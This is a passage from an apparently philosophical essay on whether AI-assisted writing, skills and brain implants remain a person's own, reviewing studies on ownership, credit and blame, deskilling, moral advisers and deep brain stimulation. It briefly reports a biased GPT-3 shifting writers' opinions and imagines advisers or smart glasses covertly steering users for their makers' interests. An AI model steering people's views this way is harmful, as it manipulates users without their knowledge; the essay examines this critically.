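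That last result should make anyone careful about using a feeling of ownership as a test of real ownership, and so should a critique of the study. Kosmyna and colleagues interpret the low ratings as a sign of weakened "cognitive agency", but Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) reply in *Comment on* that the ratings may simply reflect what people had written. A participant who says that an essay is half hers because ChatGPT wrote the other half is describing the essay correctly and has lost no sense of agency.

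Stanković and colleagues also calculate that a study of this design needed about 159 participants, so a final session with nine people in each condition can't support strong conclusions. They found that the paper contradicts itself about which group quoted its essays better in that session, and that it reports interview answers for only some participants. For instance, the published ownership answers from the first session cover 15 of the 18 ChatGPT users and 13 of the 18 search-engine users.

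The most striking result was that, after the first session, none of the 18 ChatGPT users could correctly quote a sentence from the essay they had just finished, while most people in the other groups could. Someone who can't recall a line of her own essay may not have thought much about whether she agreed with it. But in the second session, when participants expected the question, 14 of the 18 managed to quote a sentence. Remembering a sentence is also different from understanding an argument. The interviewers asked people to summarize their main points, but the paper doesn't report how well participants did.

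ChatGPT users also showed the weakest connectivity between brain areas, as measured by electrodes on the scalp. Whether relying on a chatbot weakens a person's abilities is a separate question from who owns the essay. Even if the recordings did show that people had tried less hard, someone can put little effort into an essay and still mean what it says.

### Less credit for good text than blame for bad

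Sebastian Porsdam Mann, Brian Earp and colleagues, including Nyholm, argued in 2023 that generative AI creates an asymmetry between credit and blame. A user deserves less credit for a good result than they would if they had written it themselves, but may deserve full blame for a bad one. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. To earn credit for a text, a person has to show something such as skill or effort in producing it.
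2. Typing a short prompt usually shows little of either.
3. To deserve blame, a person needs no skill. It is enough to be careless, for example by publishing a text without checking it, or to use it to do harm.
4. The software can therefore take over most of what earns credit and leave the user's duty to check as it was.

In *Losing Our Voice?*, Robbins and Blundell (2025) mention two American lawyers who had to admit that a language model had invented court decisions they cited in a lawsuit against Walmart. Nobody would excuse the lawyers just because the software made the cases up. Yet if it had found a real and decisive precedent that every other lawyer had missed, they would have deserved only modest praise for asking the question.

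This pattern is older than AI. A man who forwards a brilliant joke gets no credit for wit, but people can rightly blame him for spreading a malicious rumour if he forwards one. In the terms used above, credit mostly depends on causing, while blame depends on answerability, so a person can easily deserve one without the other.

The asymmetry between credit and blame has limits. A lawyer who reads all 30 cases an assistant finds and recognizes which one will persuade the judge has used a good deal of skill, and deserves credit for it. A user deserves less blame for an error that a careful reader would have missed. The asymmetry is greatest when someone publishes the answer to a single prompt, and shrinks as the person does more of the work.

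### A model trained on the user's own writing

Leila might answer that her assistant learned to write from ten years of her own letters. Such a model copies her turns of phrase, so some of the skill in its output came from her. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues tested whether this kind of personalization affects credit and blame in an experiment published in 2024, with 1,802 people in the United States, Britain, China and Singapore. Participants judged someone who had produced a beneficial or harmful text with a standard language model, a model personalized on that person's earlier writing, or no AI. For beneficial texts, they generally gave users of the personalized model more credit than they gave users of the standard one. The type of model did not significantly affect blame, with a partial exception among the Chinese participants.

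So personalization seems to narrow the gap between credit and blame, at least in the eyes of onlookers. That makes some sense, because earlier researchers deserve part of the credit for a machine's proof that builds on their work, and a writer whose letters trained a model is in a similar position. But she deserves credit mainly for the style. If the model produces a tactful way to mention the ruined wedding, and nothing in her old letters resembles it, she can't claim that idea just because she wrote the letters.

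Writers do not seem to feel more or less ownership of a text when the model has been tuned on their own writing. In the postcard study, half the participants got texts from such a model, and Draxler and colleagues found no effect on ownership. This evidence is limited, because each half had only about 15 people and the analysis favoured "no difference" by odds of just 2.4 to 1. Both halves had also been told that their model was personalized, so the study compared real personalization with belief in it alone, and had no group that knew it was using an ordinary model.

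Later work is no more encouraging for Leila. *AI Personalization Paradox* (2026) reports that personalized AI undermined people's autonomy and ownership in writing. The professional writers in Hwang and colleagues' study used two versions of GPT-4, one of which imitated samples of their writing. They liked the imitation but also wanted a tool that would help them grow as writers. For many of them, authenticity lay in the process of writing, which one compared to a tree where anyone can have the same idea for a trunk but each writer grows a different branch. A model that has learned a writer's habits may give her less reason to develop new ones.

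### What readers make of it

The customer's disappointment with Leila's letter is typical. In 2025, Jessica Reif, Richard Larrick and Jack Soll reported four experiments with 4,439 participants. People expected others to see them as less competent and less motivated if they used AI at work, and others did judge them that way. *PAUSE* (2026) cites a 2023 study of email in which AI-drafted replies were more polished and more positive, but recipients who suspected AI use trusted the sender less.

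Admitting to using AI does not remove the penalty. Across 13 experiments, also published in 2025, Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann found that people trusted those who disclosed their use of AI less than those who said nothing, and trusted those exposed by someone else even less. This gives writers a reason to stay silent and hope nobody finds out, which may partly explain what happened with the postcards. Kadlac's rule, that people should disclose what others can reasonably expect to know, would still require telling a customer who composed an apology, though probably not who composed a price list.

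Part of the penalty comes from the label alone. In *The Human-Authorship Halo*, Haverals and Martin (2026) used 30 passages from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, which retells one dull incident on a bus in many different styles. They had GPT-4 write a rival version of each and asked 556 people which version better matched the intended style. Without labels, people chose the AI version 55.3% of the time. They chose it 47.8% of the time with correct labels and 61.5% of the time when the labels were swapped, so that the AI version appeared to be Queneau's. The passages were the same throughout, so the 13.7-point difference between correct and swapped labels came from the labels.

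Some of this bias may be respect for a famous author, since the human label named Queneau. Haverals and Martin repeated the test with neutral labels, but only on AI models. The 13 models in the main experiment were more biased than the people, with a shift of 34.3 points. Screening software could therefore mark down an applicant who admits to using AI more than a human reader would.

These participants were making a mistake, because who wrote a passage has no bearing on whether it sounds Cockney. The customer isn't making that mistake, because she wants to know whether Leila is sorry, and how Leila produced the letter is evidence about that. The label studies show that readers overreact to AI where authorship is irrelevant, but they don't show that readers are wrong to care about authorship in a personal letter.

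Readers may also be more relaxed about AI use in creative work. Hwang and colleagues gave 30 keen readers three pieces by the same writer, one written alone and two with AI, and asked them to rate how much they liked each out of five. Without labels, the average ratings ranged only from 3.65 to 3.88. The readers were curious about AI-assisted writing, and rated the two assisted pieces as preserving the writer's voice about equally well, whether or not the tool had imitated that voice. The researchers removed seven early respondents who appeared to have had AI write their survey answers.

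### Can generated text express anything?

Robbins and Blundell think the customer's objection is more fundamental than a concern about effort or honesty. In their view, expression conveys somebody's feelings, desires or opinions. A language model has none, so its output only resembles human expression, and a person who sends it has replaced communication with something else. They add that better technology will never change this, because it follows from what communication is. They compare a generated apology to one from a partner who sends his mother to apologize for him because she is better at it, and they argue that neither another person nor an algorithm can apologize on his behalf.

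Leila may have something to express in the letter even if the model does not. The mother in the example speaks for herself, so a closer comparison would be a man who asks his mother to draft an apology, reads it, finds that it matches what he feels and signs it. That is still an apology, though perhaps not an impressive one. People have long done something similar with printed greeting cards, whose verses are written by strangers who know nothing about the occasion.

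Robbins and Blundell partly allow for this. They accept that people can transform AI output enough to make it human expression, and ask whether the person was responding to the software or using it to realize something of their own. That is a better test than asking where the words came from. It also counts against careless use. If the letter says that Leila has lain awake for three nights when she has slept well, it is a lie and expresses nothing of hers.

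Ownership ratings can't settle what counts as expression, since people may own a text in one sense and not in another. Robbins and Blundell also predict that widespread use of AI will make people distrust and undervalue writing that is entirely human. The studies of suspicion and disclosure fit the prediction about distrust. If suspicion alone lowers trust, readers can also distrust a heartfelt letter that someone spent an evening writing without AI. But the appeal of the human label suggests that people may value human writing more when they can be sure it is human.

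### When the software finds the word

People often work out what they want to say as they write, but both the critics and Leila's defence assume that she knows what she wants to say before the software helps her say it. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo (2025), in *Generative midtended cognition and Artificial Intelligence. Thinging with thinging things*, describe someone at a conference who says that Gilles Deleuze is inspiring but his writing is too... and can't find the word. A colleague offers "abstruse". The speaker uses it to finish the sentence, and the opinion is still the speaker's own.

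Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo coined the term "midtended" cognition for something between an intention and an extension of the mind. It occurs when a system's contributions become part of the process by which a person intentionally makes something, and the person keeps some sense of being its author. Its depth is how finely the person's and the system's contributions interlock, from whole texts down to single words or even movements. Its width is how much the system takes into account, from the last word typed to everything the person has ever written. Asking for a complete letter is too shallow to qualify, and they class it as conversation. Accepting suggestions word by word while steering the sentence as it grows would count.

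This describes the middle rows of the first table better than a division into "her words" and "its words". But the experiments on ownership hardly test it, because the postcards arrived as finished texts. The experiments also raise a doubt about the definition, which relies on a sense of authorship, since people who had mostly pasted in ChatGPT's essays often reported feeling full authorship.

Hwang and colleagues summarize a more direct test, in which people wrote about a topic while GPT-3, which the researchers had set to favour one side, suggested how to continue. The suggestions shifted both the opinions people expressed in their texts and the attitudes they reported afterwards. A participant could then have said sincerely that the text expressed her view. But her sincerity proves little if the suggestions helped produce that view, for the same reason that Chiang's gratitude for his brainwashing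 proved little, although a few suggested words are a far milder influence.

Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo imagine smart glasses that whisper the name of a wine as the wearer hesitates over the list, because the producer has paid for the recommendation. They suggest that a system tuned to someone's whole history can yield more authentic results than one with less information, but add that the user can't easily tell whether it is also tuned to its maker's interests.

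The speaker at the conference had an advantage over the wearer of the glasses because he already had an opinion about Deleuze. He could tell that "abstruse" was right and would have rejected "charming". Leila can make the same check as she writes. If she types "I am so" and the software offers "sorry for any inconvenience", she may notice that she is ashamed and write that instead. If she accepts the phrase because it is there, she has still chosen the words and must answer for them, but she has told the customer less than she felt.

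## Is an ability one's own if it disappears without the machine?

Suppose Leila's internet connection fails on a morning when she has a tax form to finish, a supplier to answer and 47 crates to price. For two years she has done such work well with her assistant. Without it, she is no better at tax forms than before she had it, and slower at sums. A critic might say that she had a capable assistant but never became a more capable shopkeeper herself.

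Critics object that an assistant helps people achieve more while they use it but leaves them no more able, or even less able, on their own, so the added intelligence belongs to the machine or to the person and machine together. Experiments can show whether people are less able afterwards. But to conclude that the ability was never theirs, critics must also assume that an ability is a person's own only if it survives the loss of whatever helps them.

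### What there is to lose

In *Is AI making us stupid?* (2026), the psychologists Cash, Kelly and colleagues distinguish skills from basic cognitive abilities. People learn skills, such as arithmetic or flying an aeroplane, by practising them. They use basic abilities, such as working memory and selective attention, in every skill.

Cognitive offloading, or handing a mental task to something outside the head, could therefore harm Leila in three ways. If she has never filled in a tax return, she may not learn how. If she used to be quick at sums, she may slow down. She might even become worse at keeping several figures in mind, which would affect nearly everything she does. The evidence is stronger for some of these harms than for others.

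### Practising with the answers at hand

The best-known trial on learning, reported in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024), compared three ways of practising mathematics at a large high school in Turkey in autumn 2023. Nearly 1,000 pupils in about fifty classes took part in four 90-minute sessions, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. Some practised without AI, some used GPT-4 as an ordinary chatbot, and some used a version that gave hints but held back the answer.

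KQED's *Kids Who Use ChatGPT as a Study Assistant Do Worse on Tests* reports that pupils who used the ordinary chatbot solved 48% more practice problems than those without AI, but scored 17% lower on a test without it. Pupils who used the version that gave hints solved 127% more practice problems, but did only about as well on the test as those who had practised alone. Their advantage disappeared when the tutor was gone, as we would expect if the objection is right.

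Adults can miss out on learning too. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks with a Python library that was new to them. Half had an AI assistant that could write the whole solution. On a quiz afterwards, without AI, that half averaged 50% and the others 67%, according to Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works. The paper also gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is closer to 15 percentage points. The assistant didn't make people significantly faster. The gap in scores was widest on questions about finding errors, probably because the programmers without AI had run into more errors and had to fix them.

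Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, found a smaller effect after a session of about 15 minutes. In the better controlled of their two experiments on fractions, they analysed results from 585 people, about half of whom had GPT-5 in a sidebar. After the sidebar disappeared, that half solved 71% of the last three problems, while the others solved 77%. Since people don't forget how to add fractions in 15 minutes, those with the sidebar had presumably practised less or had less patience for working things out. Their payment didn't depend on correct answers, so they had little reason to persist.

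Other trials have found that AI helps people learn. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026), 211 undergraduates had up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. Students who were free to use AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher on a test immediately afterwards and 3.9 points higher a week later, both times without AI, though the later gain was not quite statistically significant. But Contractor and Reyes also calculated an average gain of 0.19 standard deviations across 14 other experiments, which is large compared with most educational interventions.

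In all four studies, people who got explanations or hints did better afterwards than people who got answers:

| Unaided result | Answers or finished work | Hints or explanations | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues: test | 17% lower than without AI | About the same as without AI | Baseline |
| Shen and Tamkin: quiz | 39% (4 people) | 65% (7 people) | 65% to 67% |
| Liu and colleagues: fractions solved | 65% | 76% | 77% |
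| Contractor and Reyes: essay a week later | 0.14 standard deviations lower | 0.23 standard deviations higher | Baseline |

Only Bastani and colleagues assigned participants to different kinds of help. In the other studies people chose, and those who asked for explanations may have been more motivated or more able to begin with. Liu and colleagues partly ruled this out with a pretest, on which the groups did about equally well. Some groups were also very small, and Contractor and Reyes probably had fewer than ten students who used AI only to do the work for them.

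Time may explain some of the disagreement between the trials. Contractor and Reyes gave everyone the same 35 minutes, and students who spent less time writing spent more time reading. At home, pupils can stop early. *AI's learning penalty is avoidable* (Miller, 2026) describes a study that followed 26,811 secondary-school pupils in China for 30 months. Those who took up AI got 18% higher homework scores in 30% less time, but their exam scores fell by 20%. AI users who spent as long on homework as non-users had similar exam results.

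That study used a questionnaire in which pupils reported their own AI use, not an experiment, according to *越会用AI的人，学习能力退化得越快* (2026), an account by the Chinese technology outlet 极客公园. The account puts the fall in exam scores at 1.4 standard deviations, almost twice the gap that Shen and Tamkin found between programmers with and without AI. An effect that large is reason to suspect that some of the pupils had also lost interest in school for other reasons.

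Software designed as a tutor does not always help. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) reports a trial with 165 British pupils, whose success rate on new problems was 66.2% after help from Google's LearnLM and 60.7% after help from human tutors alone. But *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, by Liu, Sweet and colleagues, reports a trial with 2,379 students at the University of Maryland in autumn 2025, in which final grades were 0.37 standard deviations lower in classes with an AI tutor than in other classes on the same course. Students with the tutor also took much less part in online course activities. About 74% of their requests to the tutor were for information, explanations or solutions, and fewer than 1% were for feedback on their own work. Grades are not the same as an unaided test, but these results give little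 reason to think that the tutor made students more able.

### Nineteen endoscopists

The main evidence that experts can lose a skill comes from four clinics in Poland. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 doctors who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera, looking for adenomas, which are growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021 the clinics introduced software that marks suspicious spots on the screen, but used it only on some days. In the three months before, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients. In the three months after, the rate was 22.4% among 648 patients examined without the software.

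The doctors may have become less skilled, but other things changed too. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, and the clinics carried out almost twice as many examinations in the second period, on a different mix of patients. Margondai and colleagues note that neither the average number of adenomas per examination nor the number of advanced adenomas fell significantly, which is hard to reconcile with a loss of skill. Even with the software, the doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, fewer than before they had it. That difference could be due to chance. If it isn't, either the doctors had lost more skill than the software made up for, or something else at the clinics had changed.

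Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the doctors became less motivated and less focused when working without the software. If so, the doctors might have needed retraining less than a reminder to concentrate, since a doctor who looks less carefully still knows what an adenoma looks like. A study by Okumura and colleagues provides evidence against deskilling. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, a commentary on that study, interprets its results as a "reassuring signal" about such software.

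The evidence from aviation is better established. According to Margondai and colleagues, pilots who rely on automation largely keep their manual skills but get worse at tracking the situation, diagnosing failures and deciding what to do next. Cash and colleagues think the general worry about losing skills is well founded, because people keep skills by using them.

They are less worried about basic abilities. People who train on memory or attention tasks get better at those tasks but hardly any better in general, so the underlying capacities seem hard to change. This is some reason to expect that offloading won't damage them much, though capacities that are hard to improve may still be easy to harm. Cash and colleagues note that schooling is associated with modest changes in basic abilities, and they leave open what offloading might do to young children, or to anyone over decades. We can't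 settle this from the weak brain connectivity that Kosmyna and colleagues recorded while people wrote with ChatGPT, since it may only show that the writers were doing less of the work.

Research on earlier technologies is somewhat reassuring. Margondai and colleagues cite two reviews, of 79 and 54 classroom studies, in which using calculators improved pupils' mathematical skills. Another review, covering more than 400,000 older adults, found less cognitive impairment among those who used more technology, though this may be partly because people stop using technology as their memory fails. However, a language model can compose a person's argument for them, which a calculator cannot do. Margondai and colleagues treat this as a reason generative AI might be different, not as proof that it is.

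### Spectacles, pacemakers and paper

Even if the evidence turned out as badly as critics fear, they would still need the principle that an ability is not a person's own if it disappears when the aid is removed. We can call this the removal test.

An ability can be a person's own even if it disappears without a device. A short-sighted woman can't read a road sign without her spectacles, but she is the one who reads it when she has them on. A man with a pacemaker who climbs a hill has made the climb himself, even though he might have collapsed halfway up without the device. Writing is a closer comparison to machine-augmented intelligence because it takes over some mental work, which is why Plato condemned it. A historian couldn't produce a chapter without her books, notes and paper, but people still regard the scholarship as hers.

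The historian would keep a great deal of her ability if her notes burned, because she would still know what counts as good evidence and could start again. The removal test is useful for identifying such abilities, since whatever a person can still do without the aid is surely her own ability. But the test doesn't show that the aid alone accounts for everything she can no longer do. The short-sighted woman uses her own knowledge of the language when she reads the sign, even though that knowledge doesn't help her while the letters are blurred.

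Depending on a device can still be unwise. If the company behind Leila's assistant withdrew it or doubled its price, she would struggle to run the shop. That is a good reason to have a backup, as a traveller might pack spare glasses, but it doesn't make her ability any less her own.

The critic has a better case if the person has lost her understanding of the work. A pupil who copies a solution from GPT-4 may not know why it is correct. As the faulty arithmetic implant showed, someone who can't catch an error also has little claim to the skill. This danger is real, because the programmers who used AI fell furthest behind in finding errors, and the pilots got worse at diagnosing failures.

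We can discover these losses while Leila still has the assistant, by asking her why a total is right or by slipping in a wrong one to see whether she notices. This test is fairer than the removal test, because a woman who needs her spectacles can pass it while wearing them. It will get harder to pass as assistants improve, since they already do work that most users couldn't check step by step. Users can sometimes check the result another way, such as by running the code, but they learn less about why it works.

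People can also lose an activity that was worth doing themselves. This could be a loss even if the machine never made a mistake and they understood everything it did.

### What Theodore can hand over

Erler and Müller imagine a man called Theodore who wants to invest his savings for retirement but doesn't want to learn how to invest. He leaves most of the decisions to an adviser he trusts, human or artificial, and doesn't develop his own skills. They don't think he deserves criticism for this. Although he can't claim to be a good investor, he never wanted to be one, and he can spend his time on things he finds more rewarding.

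In a 2018 paper, John Danaher treats using AI assistants as a kind of outsourcing and considers the complaints that it makes people's minds degenerate, robs them of autonomy and weakens the virtues they need in dealing with one another. He finds some legitimate concerns but no decisive objection, and he also avoids a general verdict. Erler and Müller cite him on the danger that people who regularly outsource their reasoning will lose the ability to reason through lack of practice, so that augmentation becomes a form of regression. How much that loss matters depends partly on whether the reasoning was worth doing for its own sake or only for its result.

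Erler and Müller think moral reasoning is different from investing. If Theodore always deferred to an AI adviser on serious moral choices and could only repeat its reasons, he would arguably have failed to develop an important part of himself as a human person.

Suppose Theodore's mother can no longer live alone, and the adviser tells him to find her a care home instead of taking her in. This may be the right decision, but when she asks why he doesn't want her to live with him, he has to read the reasons from his phone, and if she disputes one, he has to consult it again. He owes her an explanation, which he wouldn't owe anyone for his pension fund, and she wants it from him.

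He is also less able to check this advice. After ten years he can compare his investments with the market, but he has no similar benchmark for whether he treated his mother well. To judge that, he needs the moral understanding that he has left to the adviser.

Someone who favours delegation could reply that Theodore's mother's welfare matters more than his moral development. If the adviser chooses better than he does, it would be self-indulgent of him to practise his judgement on her. This reply is strong when a mistake would be disastrous or there is no time to think. It is weaker here because, after choosing a home, Theodore will still have to decide how often to visit, what to say when she is unhappy and when to admit that the move was a mistake. If he doesn't understand what she has lost, he will probably do these things badly, however good the original advice was.

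Erler and Müller also consider the reply that the adviser has become part of Theodore's mind, but that depends on the extended mind thesis.

### A verdict or a question

How much Theodore loses also depends on what his adviser does. In 2018 Alberto Giubilini and Julian Savulescu proposed an artificial moral adviser that would have more information than any human expert and be better able to process it. As Erler and Müller describe it, the user would state his values, and the adviser would work out what they imply and suggest the best course of action. In 2020 Francisco Lara and Jan Deckers proposed an adviser that would use Socratic questioning to help the user think more carefully and reach a sounder opinion himself.

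Giubilini and Savulescu's adviser has one clear advantage for authenticity because its verdicts are supposed to follow from the user's own values. But stated values rarely settle a hard case. Theodore may value both loyalty to his mother and a happy marriage, and discover how much each matters to him only when they conflict. If the adviser weighs them for him, it helps decide what his values are as well as applying them.

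A Socratic adviser might ask Theodore what his mother has said she wants, or whether he would accept the same reasons from his sister. If he lost the adviser after a year, he could still ask himself such questions. The Turkish trial gives this idea limited support, since pupils did better on the test after practising with hints than after practising with the ordinary chatbot. But they did no better than pupils who had practised alone, so a Socratic adviser might protect Theodore's judgement without improving it. The trial also tested mathematics, and its results may not carry over well to ethics.

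Questions can also steer people. If the adviser keeps asking how lonely his mother would be in a home and never mentions his marriage, Theodore may reach the conclusion the adviser was designed to favour and believe he reached it by himself. A plain recommendation would be easier to recognize as someone else's view.

Erler and Müller accept that an adviser that gives verdicts might enrich Theodore's moral thinking if he overruled it, or followed its advice only after considering the reasons carefully. But people often take the easy option. In Liu and colleagues' second experiment, 61% of the people given an assistant said they had used it mainly to get answers. Theodore could guard against this by making up his own mind and writing down his reasons before he asks for the verdict. If the adviser disagreed, he could compare its verdict with his own and try to find out which of them had missed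 something.

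## Do brain implants change who their users are?

Theodore can disagree with his adviser because it only gives him words to think about. A device that stimulated his brain could change his mood or his desires before he had weighed any advice. Critics fear that such treatment might turn a patient into somebody else. Many patients have lived with brain stimulators for years, and researchers have asked them whether this happened.

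In deep brain stimulation, a surgeon places thin electrodes deep inside the brain and runs wires under the skin to a battery-powered pulse generator, usually in the chest. Clinicians adjust the current until it relieves the symptoms with tolerable side effects, and they can change it or switch it off later. For Parkinson's disease, surgeons usually target the subthalamic nucleus to reduce tremor, stiffness and other movement problems. *Neural Implants* (Saver, 2026) lists Parkinson's disease and epilepsy among the conditions for which stimulating devices are established treatments. *Deep Brain Stimulation* (Ineichen, Baumann-Vogel and Christen, 2016) reported that more than 100,000 patients had received the treatment over 25 years. Doctors also use it for some psychiatric patients whom drugs and talking therapy have not helped.

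### Estranged, or more themselves

In the early 2000s, researchers asked people with Parkinson's disease how they had adjusted to their deep brain stimulators. Some said they no longer recognized themselves. *Clarifying the Normative Significance of ‘Personality Changes’ Following Deep Brain Stimulation* (Pugh, 2020) recounts how these interviews led to many papers on self-estrangement. The philosopher Frederic Gilbert and others later studied 17 people with stimulators and found that those who had felt most alienated by their illness before surgery felt most estranged from themselves after it.

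In *Embodiment and Estrangement*, Gilbert, Cook and colleagues (2017) use "self-estrangement" broadly. People with the deteriorative form feel powerless or out of control, while those with the restorative form feel newly capable, sometimes more capable than they really are.

The most encouraging interviews are with people who have obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD), which causes recurring unwanted thoughts and an urge to repeat acts such as washing or counting. For *Becoming more oneself?*, de Haan, Rietveld and colleagues (2017) interviewed 18 patients with OCD in Amsterdam, between 6 and 91 months after surgery. They asked whether the patients felt they had changed as a person, and deliberately let them decide what that meant. Thirteen felt they had become more themselves, four felt they had not changed, and one felt she had become less herself.

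A patient delighted with her new confidence could count as estranged in Gilbert's terms and as more herself in de Haan's, so the two sets of results conflict less than they seem to. The figure of 13 out of 18 also does not estimate the rate among all patients, because the researchers chose a varied group and therapists sometimes recommended people who had unusual experiences or described them well.

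The patients' own accounts are more informative than the totals. One woman, whom the study calls Lea, said that before treatment the compulsions came first, with Lea somewhere behind them, and that now Lea was in the foreground. "Janet" disliked many of the changes. She spoke her mind more, lost friends over it and cared less about other people. But she thought this was who she really was, and that OCD had made her adapt too much to others. The woman who felt less herself overall complained of a short temper. For a time she had also wanted sex constantly, and felt as if the desires belonged to someone else standing next to her. After her therapist changed the settings, she was "me again" as far as her libido was concerned.

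"Adrian", who had developed OCD at 13, lost about 95% of his compulsions with his implant. He called himself Adrian-2, began listening to Johnny Cash instead of the Rolling Stones, and thought he was turning into the man he would have been without the disorder. His evidence was that he had started doing things his father used to do. His wife was glad that he suffered less but felt that he was not the man she had married. He talked to strangers in shops and didn't notice when he annoyed people. When clinicians tried other settings, the compulsions came back immediately.

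The true-self account seems to support Adrian, but neither he nor his wife had ever known an adult Adrian without OCD. His resemblance to his father is weak evidence, since a side effect could make a man talkative whether or not his father was. His wife's view is not decisive either, because he already had OCD when she married him.

### How well documented are the changes?

Stimulation may also affect the judgement patients use to assess it. De Haan and colleagues cite a study of 40 people with Parkinson's disease who had become more impulsive three months after surgery. Relatives noticed that they acted without thinking ahead, but the patients did not report this.

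*Personality Trait Changes After Device-Aided Therapy* compares how 17 Parkinson's patients treated with brain stimulation and their close relatives rated the patients' personalities. Twelve patients said they had become less extraverted, and 14 relatives said the patient had become more neurotic, meaning more prone to anxiety and low mood. But both groups gave their ratings from memory, typically about four years after treatment began, and Parkinson's disease gets worse over such a period with or without a stimulator. By contrast, participants in *Parkinson’s Disease and Deep Brain Stimulation Have an Impact on My Life* tended to feel more like the people they had been before they fell ill. One was happy to call himself a cyborg and was surprised when his doctor insisted that he was a person.

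Gilbert and others have argued that the ethical debate has run ahead of the evidence. The literature gives them some support. A review of ten years of work, *Current Neuroethical Perspectives on Deep Brain Stimulation and Neuromodulation for Neuropsychiatric Disorders*, included 77 texts, of which 65 were reviews, commentaries or other opinion, ten were interview studies and only two reported original quantitative data. Wilt, Merner and colleagues (2021) also note a lack of randomized trials in *Does Personality Change Follow Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson's Disease Patients?*

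In *Evidence-Based Neuroethics, Deep Brain Stimulation and Personality*, Pugh, Pycroft and colleagues (2018) reply that the trials Gilbert wants may not be able to show whether stimulation directly causes changes in personality. A trial that compares patients with the current on and off can detect an effect that comes and goes with the current, but it would miss a change that took two years because the patient first had to recover, find work and make friends. Most of de Haan's patients also had behavioural therapy as part of the treatment, and some still took medication.

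The best evidence that the current itself can change a person comes from cases like that of the unwanted libido, in which the change went away after clinicians altered the settings. These cases don't show how often such changes happen.

Feeling like oneself is also different from being able to decide for oneself. In 2013 the philosopher Felicitas Kraemer discussed a Dutch man with Parkinson's disease whose stimulator made him manic. With the stimulator off, he was bedridden but could make competent decisions, and in that state he chose to have it switched on and to live in a psychiatric hospital. Kraemer argued that authenticity and autonomy can conflict in such a case, because a patient may feel authentic only when he can't decide competently. A doctor who asked this man only whether he felt like himself could overlook his incapacity, while asking only about competence could miss the problem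 of a patient like the woman whose desires seemed to belong to someone standing next to her.

### An implant that only gave warnings

The implant in *Embodiment and Estrangement* sent no current into the brain. It was for people whose epilepsy drugs did not control, and it worked as follows:

1. Electrodes on the surface of the brain recorded its electrical activity.
2. The researchers used each patient's recordings to fit an algorithm that recognized the patterns that tended to come before that patient's seizures.
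3. Wires ran through the neck to a unit under the collarbone, which sent its data to a hand-held device.
4. When a seizure seemed likely, the device alerted the patient with a light or a sound. The patient could then take medication or move somewhere safe.

Surgeons at three Australian hospitals gave the implant to 15 people. Gilbert and colleagues interviewed six of them, five in person and one by email.

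| Patient | Attitude to epilepsy | Effect of the implant |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | It interrupted his life | More confidence and control, but not changed as a person |
| 2 | Part of me | More confidence to do unusual things |
| 3 | Pretended it didn't exist | No control, and depression |
| 4 | Part of me | Ignored the warnings |
| 5 | Part of me | More confidence in some respects |
| 6 | Had always disliked it | "It became me" |

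Patient 6 said the device was "like an alien at first", and later compared it to a teddy bear that was there every night. It let her bake and shower safely and make decisions without worrying about what might happen. She felt she had found herself with it and that nothing could stop her. Patient 3 described her device as "always beeping and always red". She had coped with epilepsy by not thinking of herself as an epileptic, and the device reminded her all day that she was one, so accurate warnings could have hurt her as much as false ones.

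The three patients who already regarded epilepsy as part of themselves reported no great change in who they were. The two strongest reactions came from the women who had rejected the illness, which fits the earlier finding about patients who felt alienated before surgery. Six people are too few to establish a pattern, but Gilbert and colleagues suggest that doctors might, for now, decline to implant such devices in patients whose illness already troubles their self-image. That policy would have spared Patient 3 but might also have excluded Patient 6, who gained the most.

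The implant changed both women only through the warnings it gave them. A device can therefore alter a person's sense of self without directly altering the brain, and a phone app might do the same if its warnings mattered as much.

### Rita Leggett loses her implant

Rita Leggett, whom researchers call Patient R, received a seizure-warning implant at the Royal Melbourne Hospital in November 2010. *Do Brain Implants Change Your Identity?* reports that she was 49 and had suffered from epilepsy since birth. The warnings let her take medication in time and plan her days, and she led an almost normal life. In *Expanding the mind and rights of patients with implantable BCIs*, Cassinadri and Ienca (2024) describe how she came to feel that the device was part of her and had given her new abilities to plan, make decisions and regulate herself.

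In 2013 the manufacturer went bankrupt. Implants of this kind need new batteries, recalibration and software updates, and the sponsors of a trial have no legal duty to provide them unless the trial agreement says so. Leggett wanted to keep her device, but keeping it without support would have exposed her to harm, so surgeons removed it. She said she had lost a part of herself that could never be replaced. According to a 2023 study of her case by Gilbert and others, the emotional harm lasted for years.

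The surgeons may have been right that removal was safer by then. If anyone wronged her, it was mainly by starting the trial without a plan for how it would end. The Declaration of Helsinki, the main international code for medical research, calls for participants to keep access to something a trial has found beneficial if they still need it.

What Leggett lost when her implant was removed depends partly on whether it was part of her mind. If her mind was confined to her brain, the implant supported her thinking from outside, and removing it harmed her through the distress and loss of abilities that followed. *Right to mental integrity and neurotechnologies* suggests that on this view removal might even seem to free her from constant interference with her mental states, and mentions electrical currents that altered them. But her device only recorded and warned, so it produced no such currents.

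If her mind extended into the device, as Otto's may extend into his notebook, removing the device took away part of her mind. *Right to mental integrity and neurotechnologies* argues that this could infringe her right to mental integrity even if she had suffered no distress, just as tearing the museum's address out of Otto's notebook could infringe his. She would not need to prove psychological damage. The same reasoning applies to other belongings, and the paper accepts that prison could infringe an inmate's mental integrity simply by separating him from his phone.

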